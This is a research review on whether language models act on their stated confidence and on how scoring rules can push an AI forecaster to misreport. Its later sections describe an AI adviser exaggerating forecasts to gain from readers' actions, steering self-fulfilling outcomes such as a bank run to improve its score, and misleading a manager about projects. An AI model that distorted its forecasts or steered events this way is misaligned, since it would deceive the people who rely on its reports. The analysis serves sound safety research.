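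In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, before they attempted any. All the models were overconfident on average, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

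The researchers then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for a failure, so an agent interested only in profit should have accepted whenever its forecast of success was above 50%. Each of 512 sequences had nine contracts, and the model learned the result of each contract it accepted before seeing the next. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would succeed at half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

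This design separates bad forecasts from bad use of forecasts. A model that gives every task an 80% chance and accepts them all is using its forecasts correctly. It expects to earn 60 cents per contract but will earn nothing. GPT-4.1 behaved much like this. Its forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the offers, and its profit rose. It now turned down more of the tasks it was less likely to solve, although it was no better than before at identifying them.

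Barkan and colleagues conclude that every model's decisions were approximately rational given its forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and these thresholds classified nearly all the decisions correctly. But this test is lenient, because if a model accepted 95% of its contracts at random, a threshold of zero, which accepts every contract, would classify 95% of its decisions correctly.

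They also worked out a utility function for each model from its thresholds. Let $u(w)$ be the utility of a total profit of $w$ dollars, and let $t$ be the forecast at which the model is indifferent between accepting and declining. Then

$$t\,[u(w+1)-u(w)]=(1-t)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)].$$

If the threshold is 70%, the next dollar is worth three sevenths as much as the last one, which is strong risk aversion. All the models were risk-averse by this measure. Every utility function also rose with profit, which Barkan and colleagues count as further evidence of rationality, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 100%.

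The models' apparent caution may have come from the prompt, which instructed them to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing and to treat earlier failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence. A model that took "confident" to mean at least a 75% chance of success would look risk-averse even if it had no dislike of losses.

In a final experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software problems, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and forecast their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, so they got better at telling the two apart at first, but ended up worse than when they started. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and models with extended reasoning did no better than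 those without it.

### Altering confidence inside the model

These experiments show only that confidence and action are somewhat correlated. An obscure question might lower a model's confidence and also make it decline to answer, without the confidence affecting the decision. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by changing the model's confidence directly.

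They first asked four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. They measured confidence from the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to be calibrated. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. A model that acts on its confidence should abstain when its earlier confidence was low.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easy it was to find relevant information. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. One would expect this from an agent that loses a little over three times as much for a wrong answer as it gains for a right one, although the prompt gave no payoffs and only included the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

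GPT-4o switched only gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. On the fitted curve, it still abstained about 35% of the time at a confidence of 90%, and it answered about 21% of the time at 50%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only slightly better than the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer everything. It could have done better by relying more on its confidence, which separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.90). By a rough calculation, if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest confidence, more than nine in ten of its answers would have been right.

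For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could edit. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. They then added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without editing, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

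The questions were the same in every condition, so neither their difficulty nor their wording can explain the change. Something in the edited activations affects whether the model abstains, but it is less certain that this is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector might represent a general readiness to answer instead of an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

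A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention. But Gemma always gave its most probable response, so this shift in probability largely determines whether it abstains. The analysis therefore can't separate a change in confidence from a change in willingness to answer. A better test would build the vector from the questions without an abstention option, then check whether it also changes the model's stated confidence.

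Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain below a given confidence and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold was about 46%. By the same fitted formula, with a threshold of 75% it would be equally likely to do either at a confidence of about 96%. A cautious preference or a poor grasp of the rule could therefore make GPT-4o abstain at 90% confidence, and an observer might mistake this for a low forecast.

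The wording of the instruction also strongly affected how often models abstained. Gemma rarely abstained with the prompt used for the other models, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and picked the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Their finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained often enough to study.

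### When the action becomes fixed

The models in that study had to reply with a single digit, so they could not reason in writing. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the open model gpt-oss-20b while it reasoned about each move in a small maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze, so a consistent agent that read it correctly would always know where it was and never walk into a wall.

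The researchers trained probes to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its activations. They also inferred, from the model's own moves, how much it valued each position. Let $q$ be the decoded belief about the current state $s$, and let $g(s,a)$ be the inferred value of the state that move $a$ leads to. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by not choosing the best move:

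$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{q}[g(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[g(s,a)].$$

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 for moves made without reasoning to 0.268 for moves made after it. But the decoded beliefs became less precise, with the probe's accuracy on exact position in unfamiliar states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can make actions more consistent without making the model's beliefs about its surroundings more precise.

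This inference depends heavily on the estimated values, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. If the estimates fit the moves badly, the moves will look inconsistent even if they are consistent, so some of the fall in the gap may just reflect the better fit after reasoning. The probe's lower accuracy also doesn't show that the model had lost track of its position, because the maze was still in its prompt.

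The timing results rely less on these estimates. At up to 80 points in each chain of reasoning, the researchers made the model choose a move immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they could also find the sentence in which the model stated its final choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

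An observer can tell only in hindsight when the model has committed to a move, because even when it gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again before the end. Still, a model may settle on an action long before it states a probability at the end of its reasoning, so the probability may follow from the choice instead of guiding it.

The model's answers about its surroundings explained few of the changes in its preferred move. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked it repeatedly about neighbouring walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases did the correctness of any of these answers change too. In three cases the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then tried to move that way, which looks like a failure to use that information. Most of the other changes are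 harder to interpret because the researchers didn't ask which route was shortest. The model's choice of route, and so its next move, could change while its answers about nearby walls stayed the same.

Changing the model's written reasoning often changed its move. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if it was at least 95%. The model was therefore less likely to switch when it was more confident, as a consistent agent should be. Editing activations was much less effective. A vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector of the same size.

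### Why the results differ

The two studies that involve money seem to contradict each other, since Pal and colleagues found models acting against their beliefs and Barkan and colleagues found them acting on their forecasts. One difference is that in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same short reply, while Pal and colleagues asked for the belief separately. In a follow-up to their user-challenge experiment, Pal and colleagues had models add a confidence percentage to their first answer, and consistency with sampled confidence rose by 0.19. Writing down a probability apparently helps a model to act on it. Agreement between a forecast and a decision in one reply, like coherence within one prompt, is therefore weak evidence that the model already held the belief.

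The two studies also differ in that the betting test fixes the threshold at the market price, while the contract test uses whichever threshold fits best. Pal and colleagues also found moderately positive results in their search and user-challenge experiments, where they allowed any threshold. The abstention results fit this pattern, since GPT-4o's decisions generally followed its confidence but its threshold was far from the one in its instructions.

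Model generation can't explain why GPT-4o bet against its beliefs in one study and abstained according to its confidence in another, but it may matter more broadly. Smolin and Wilder found that contradictions such as giving an event 60% and then refusing a bet on it at two to one were much rarer in the most capable models. None of the four studies tested a leading model released in 2026, so their failure rates may be out of date. But newer models weren't always better within the studies. Claude Opus 4 did worse on the contracts than every Claude Sonnet model, including older ones.

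Longer tasks made some models' forecasts worse. It is unknown whether they also weaken the link between forecast and action, because the models in the long software tasks had no decision to make with their forecasts. An experimenter could test this by letting models abandon a task for a penalty after each tool call. Length may also help explain why editing activations worked for abstention but not in the maze. Gemma answered immediately after the edited position, whereas gpt-oss-20b could still draw on hundreds of tokens of unedited reasoning that favoured its original move.

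Some of the inconsistency researchers find probably comes from how they measure confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence in its earlier answer in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings correlated with the confidence from token probabilities at only 0.3 to 0.4, yet each measure helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the other. Neither measure captures everything that affects the decision, so an agent that looks inconsistent by one may look less so when both are used.

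A developer can avoid part of the problem by having a separate program apply the decision rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the prompt set heavy penalties for mistakes, and lost far more than they would have if a program had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. For the task that earns 1 on success and loses 3 on failure, the program would accept only when the model states more than 75%. This prevents excessive caution and failures to apply the rule, but it doesn't correct bad forecasts. If a model states 80% for tasks it completes only half the time, the program will accept all of them and lose 1 per task on average.

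## Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

A developer who doesn't trust a model to place bets or take on tasks could restrict it to answering questions, making it what writers on AI safety call an oracle. The oracle forecasts, and people decide what to do. A proper score seems a natural reward for its forecasts, but it guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only if the oracle values each extra point equally, has no other goals, and cannot affect the event. If any of these conditions fails, a false report can be the best one, even if the oracle has a definite belief and understands the rule perfectly.

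### Risk aversion

Suppose an adviser receives 1 minus the Brier loss and values each payoff at its square root, so that extra payoff matters less the more it already has. It believes an event has an 80% chance. An honest report pays 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A report of 74% pays 0.93 and 0.45. The average payoff drops slightly, from 0.840 to 0.836, but the adviser prefers the smaller spread. Its expected utility is

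$$0.8\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2}+0.2\sqrt{1-q^2},$$

which is highest at about $q=0.74$.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under any of the usual proper rules, a risk-averse forecaster of a yes-or-no event reports a number closer to 50% than their belief, and that the gap grows with risk aversion. Changing the payment can help, but the right change depends on the forecaster's utility function. For the adviser with square-root utility, scaling all payoffs up or down has no effect on the best report, but adding a fixed fee does because it makes the adviser richer whatever happens. A fee of 3 on top of the score raises the adviser's best report to about 79%.

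Experimenters have another remedy, the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a single prize. Someone who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Since the only possible payoffs are the prize or nothing, a person who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

### How people respond to the incentives

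In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) tested the ordinary quadratic rule, a rescaled Brier score, on 93 people who knew the true probabilities. Participants reported 50%, the only report that pays the same whatever happens, on 15.3% of occasions, although it was the right answer on only 5%. The researchers used each person's reports of known probabilities to correct their reports about uncertain events. The correction reduced the contradictions between reports for events and for their complements but didn't remove them, so risk attitudes were only part of the cause.

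Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule does better. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, say 8 in 10, and then asked how likely red was, so the right answer was the number the students had just read. Every group heard that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning $8, but only some groups saw the chances of winning that each possible report would give them. One group also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning.

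| What participants saw | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chances for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing people the incentive roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The figures make hedging look like a small sacrifice. Someone who knows the chance is 80% and reports 70% raises their chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the unlikely outcome occurs, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the likely one does. Overall, the false report lowers their chance of winning by one percentage point. The calculator should have helped anyone who couldn't combine the two figures. It seems to have helped somewhat, though its effect on the overall rate of false reports wasn't statistically significant.

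Another group started without the figures and learned them from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. Danz and colleagues take this to confirm that the incentives pull reports towards the middle. But in those last rounds, when the true chance was not 50%, most of the group's false reports erred towards the nearer extreme, 0% or 100%. The experiment is better evidence that the figures disturb honest reporting than that they push reports in any one direction.

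The disturbance can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more overconfident than women. The difference reappeared only when participants didn't see the figures. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

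Some evidence points the other way. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, gave 21 people a payoff table and told them that honesty was in their interest. They inferred each person's beliefs from their choices among gambles. The inferred beliefs differed from the reports by 3.6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. In a second experiment, people who received a flat fee tried as hard and judged as well as people paid according to the rule. The first experiment could easily have missed a modest bias, because the sample was small and the analysis left out three people whose choices were inconsistent.

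### Gains from the event and from its readers

An adviser may also gain or lose from the event itself. If it cares only about its average payoff and can't affect the event, this stake gives it no reason to lie, because its report doesn't change what it gains or loses from the event. But a risk-averse adviser can use the forecast as insurance. If the adviser with square-root utility also receives 1 when the event happens, its best report falls from 74% to about 68%, because a lower report pays more when the event doesn't happen. *Eliciting Beliefs*, which combines theory with an experiment, finds that larger payments, a stake in the event, and opportunities to hedge distort people's reports in complex ways.

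A gain from what readers do with the forecast is more troublesome, because it can corrupt even an adviser that is indifferent to risk. Suppose the adviser gains $k$ for each unit by which it raises the stated probability. It then maximizes

$$-(q-p)^2+kq,$$

and the best report is $q=p+k/2$. If $k$ is 0.2, the adviser overstates the probability by ten percentage points, giving up 0.01 in score to gain 0.02. However small the stake, some exaggeration pays, because the Brier loss is almost flat around the honest report. Making the score ten times as valuable would cut the exaggeration to one point but not to zero.

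Forecasts are distorted in a different pattern when readers act only above a threshold. Suppose a bank rejects a loan when the forecast probability of default exceeds 40%, and the adviser gains 0.01 from each rejection. The adviser will report just over 40% whenever its own estimate is between 30% and 40%, since shifting a forecast by up to ten points lowers its expected score by at most 0.01. Its other forecasts still match its estimates, so its average score barely suffers. Instead of relying on that average, an auditor would do better to look for a cluster of forecasts just above 40% where borrowers default less often than forecast.

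Training could give a language model a stake of this kind without any plan to deceive. If the reward combines a Brier score with reader ratings, and readers rate more hopeful-sounding forecasts higher, the total has the same form as the expression above. The model would learn to exaggerate because doing so increases its reward. To misreport deliberately, the model would also have to pursue some result, predict how readers will respond to each number, and choose the number to bring that result about.

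### Forecasts that change the event

Forecasts of inflation affect prices, and forecasts of crime affect where the police patrol. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds the example of customers who change their finances to suit a bank's credit model. The classical theory excludes such cases. McCarthy (1956) assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, and *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, still assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the report.

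Suppose that reporting $q$ makes the chance of the event

$$f(q)=0.1+0.8q.$$

Only a report of 50% is self-fulfilling, meaning that it matches the chance it produces. Its expected Brier loss is 0.25, the highest of any report. If the adviser reports 0%, the chance becomes 10% and the expected loss is only 0.10. A report of 100% makes the chance 90% and has the same expected loss. The expected loss is $(q-f)^2+f(1-f)$, where the first term measures the report's error and the second the unpredictability of the event. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, the adviser can reduce the second term, because the report changes the chance of the event.

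Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem is general. They call a self-fulfilling report honest because it states what the adviser believes after making it. For every strictly proper rule, they construct cases in which exactly one report is self-fulfilling but another scores better. When they draw the influence function $f$ at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never self-fulfilling, unless it lies at either end of the probability scale.

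The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

$$q-f(q)=f'(q)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

So unless the best report is 0 or 100%, its error equals the slope of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. For example, if the forecast has a weak effect, $f(q)=0.24+0.2q$, the self-fulfilling report is 30%, but the best report is about 23%, which makes the chance about 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding upper bound for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a slope of at most $L$, the error can't exceed $L/2$.

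For other proper rules, the factor $q-\tfrac12$ becomes $G'(q)/G''(q)$, where $G$ is the convex curve that defines the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues can therefore make the error as small as they like for a yes-or-no event by choosing a curve with slope $e^{Kq}$, for which the ratio is $1/K$ everywhere. However, this makes the penalties for misreporting very uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when the influence has a slope of up to one half, $K$ must be 50, and the penalty for a small misreport is then about 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee is uneven in this way, and warn that a model trained on one might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

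They also simulated the Brier score with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated influence functions. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly the same as reporting one probability seven points too high and another seven points too low. But in these simulations the report alone determined the probabilities, which is far more influence than most forecasters have.

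Even an honest forecast can do harm if several possible forecasts would be self-fulfilling. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast were 10%, 60% or 90%, that figure would become the actual probability of a run. Under the exponential rule, the AI always gains by making a run more likely, so it reports about 90% and helps to cause one. Reversing the rule would make it report about 10%. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires knowing in advance which outcome is bad.

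### Sealed and conditional forecasts

One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody sees before the event resolves. A developer could seal a random tenth of the forecasts, publish the rest, and reward the adviser only for the sealed ones. The adviser then gains nothing by using its forecasts to influence events. But it takes 3,500 questions to get 350 scores, and each forecast gives the chance of an event assuming nobody reads the forecast. If such a forecast gives an epidemic a 90% chance, publishing it might lead people to stay at home and lower the chance to 20%. The 90% is a useful warning, but it is too high once the forecast is published.

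Conditional forecasts can be right even when the forecast changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one allows them, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be. Boeken and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, which here is distancing.

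The adviser can still influence which condition comes about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a manager wants the project with the better chance of success. One project has a 50% chance and the other 25%. If the adviser is honest, the manager picks the first, and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the second. The false forecast is then never scored, because the first project isn't tried, and the adviser's honest forecast for the second has an expected loss of 0.1875.

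The manager could keep the adviser honest by sometimes choosing projects at random, but would then have to carry out some bad ones. The manager could instead pay the adviser a share of the manager's own benefit. This requires the manager to put a value on every outcome, and avoiding that is one reason to want an adviser that only forecasts.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes asking two or more advisers about each project and giving each adviser its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the manager to a more predictable project raises everyone's score equally, so an adviser gains nothing by doing it. The manager believes the most favourable forecast for each project and picks the project that then looks best. Suppose two advisers believe the better project has a 50% chance of success, but both report 20%. If one switches to 50%, the manager picks that project,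 and the honest adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the other. Either adviser could gain by switching, so the joint lie is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager picks the best project and the advisers are honest about it.

This arrangement requires the manager to commit to believing the more optimistic adviser and ignoring the other, which is hard to do when they disagree. The advisers have little reason to be accurate about projects that the manager won't choose. The main proof also assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Finally, competition works only with conditional forecasts. In the example where $f(q)=0.1+0.8q$, suppose the public follows one adviser and a rival reports 50%. The first adviser can report 0%, make the event unlikely, and beat the rival by 0.15.

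Hudson also trained models in a toy environment that rewarded steering. Models trained on the competitive score didn't learn to steer. Training on that score also removed steering from models that had already learned it, faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive did. These results are encouraging for the competitive score as a remedy, but because the environment was built to produce steering, we can't infer from it how often steering would arise elsewhere.

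### Rewards that ignore the forecast's effect

A developer can also have the adviser treat the event's chance as fixed while it chooses its report. After each report, the adviser observes the resulting chance and reports that next time. With $f(q)=0.1+0.8q$, a first report of 30% leads to 34%, then 37%, and eventually 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to self-fulfilling reports under suitable conditions. The adviser no longer picks the outcome that suits its score, but the outcome can then depend on the first report rather than on anyone's choice. In the bank example, the reports settle at 10% if the first is below 60% and at 90% if it is above. The method also needs many rounds of similar events. In the simpler example, it takes about 14 rounds to get from 30% to within one percentage point of 50%.

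Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding an unbiased estimate of the error alone, leaving out the unpredictability of the event. If an event can happen twice, independently and under the same forecast, with outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

$$(q-y_1)(q-y_2)$$

has an expected value of $(q-f)^2$. The self-fulfilling 50% now has an expected penalty of zero, and a report of 0% has one of 0.01. This suits a forecast that applies to many similar patients, but an election happens only once.

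All these methods aim at forecasts that come true, but such forecasts are not always informative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that are calibrated even though they shape the events they predict. It also gives examples in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always says 30% when 30% of events happen is uninformative in the same way, but a forecaster whose predictions shape events may have helped make them so unpredictable.

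### Whether present models pursue the score

These arguments describe an agent that chooses its reports to get a better score. Oesterheld and colleagues state that they assume an AI with explicit beliefs. Mentioning a scoring rule in a prompt doesn't seem to create such an agent. When Yamin and colleagues told four models that they would be scored by absolute error, which favours reports of 0 or 100%, none responded to the incentive as expected. If a model ignores an incentive that strong, there is little reason to expect it to lower an 80% forecast to 74% out of caution.

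Ordinary training also gives a model little incentive to distort its forecasts or influence outcomes. Reinforcement learning favours the reports with the highest average reward, so it is risk-neutral unless the developer or the algorithm transforms the reward. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models on events that had already resolved, so the models could not increase their reward by changing the outcomes.

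This protection would disappear if developers published a model's forecasts and trained it on what happened next. Reports that made events more predictable would then score better, and training would reinforce them even if the model did not represent the reason. The stronger the influence, the fewer forecasts this would take. In the example where a report of 0% cuts the loss from 0.25 to 0.10, about 16 independent forecasts would be enough to make the difference two standard errors. With the weaker influence, where the best report is 23% instead of 30%, it would take roughly 50,000 forecasts of each kind. Training on live events is therefore unlikely to teach a model to exploit a weak influence directly.

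Hudson describes other ways a model could come to influence the outcomes it forecasts. It might search over possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition among developers could favour systems whose forecasts come true partly because people believe them. A model trained only on past events might also learn the general aim of scoring well, then steer outcomes to achieve it once it has evidence that people will act on its forecasts. Training on past events doesn't prevent this because, until its forecasts had some influence, such a model would behave identically to one that simply forecasts well.

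An experimenter could try to distinguish honest forecasting from score-seeking by giving a model the rule $f(q)=0.1+0.8q$ and asking for a forecast that readers will see. A report of 50% would be honest, and one near 0% or 100% would suggest that the model was pursuing the score. The experiment should also include a version that explicitly asks for the report with the best expected score. If the model answers 50% there too, it may not have understood the incentive, and its honest report in the first version would be weak evidence that it doesn't pursue the score.
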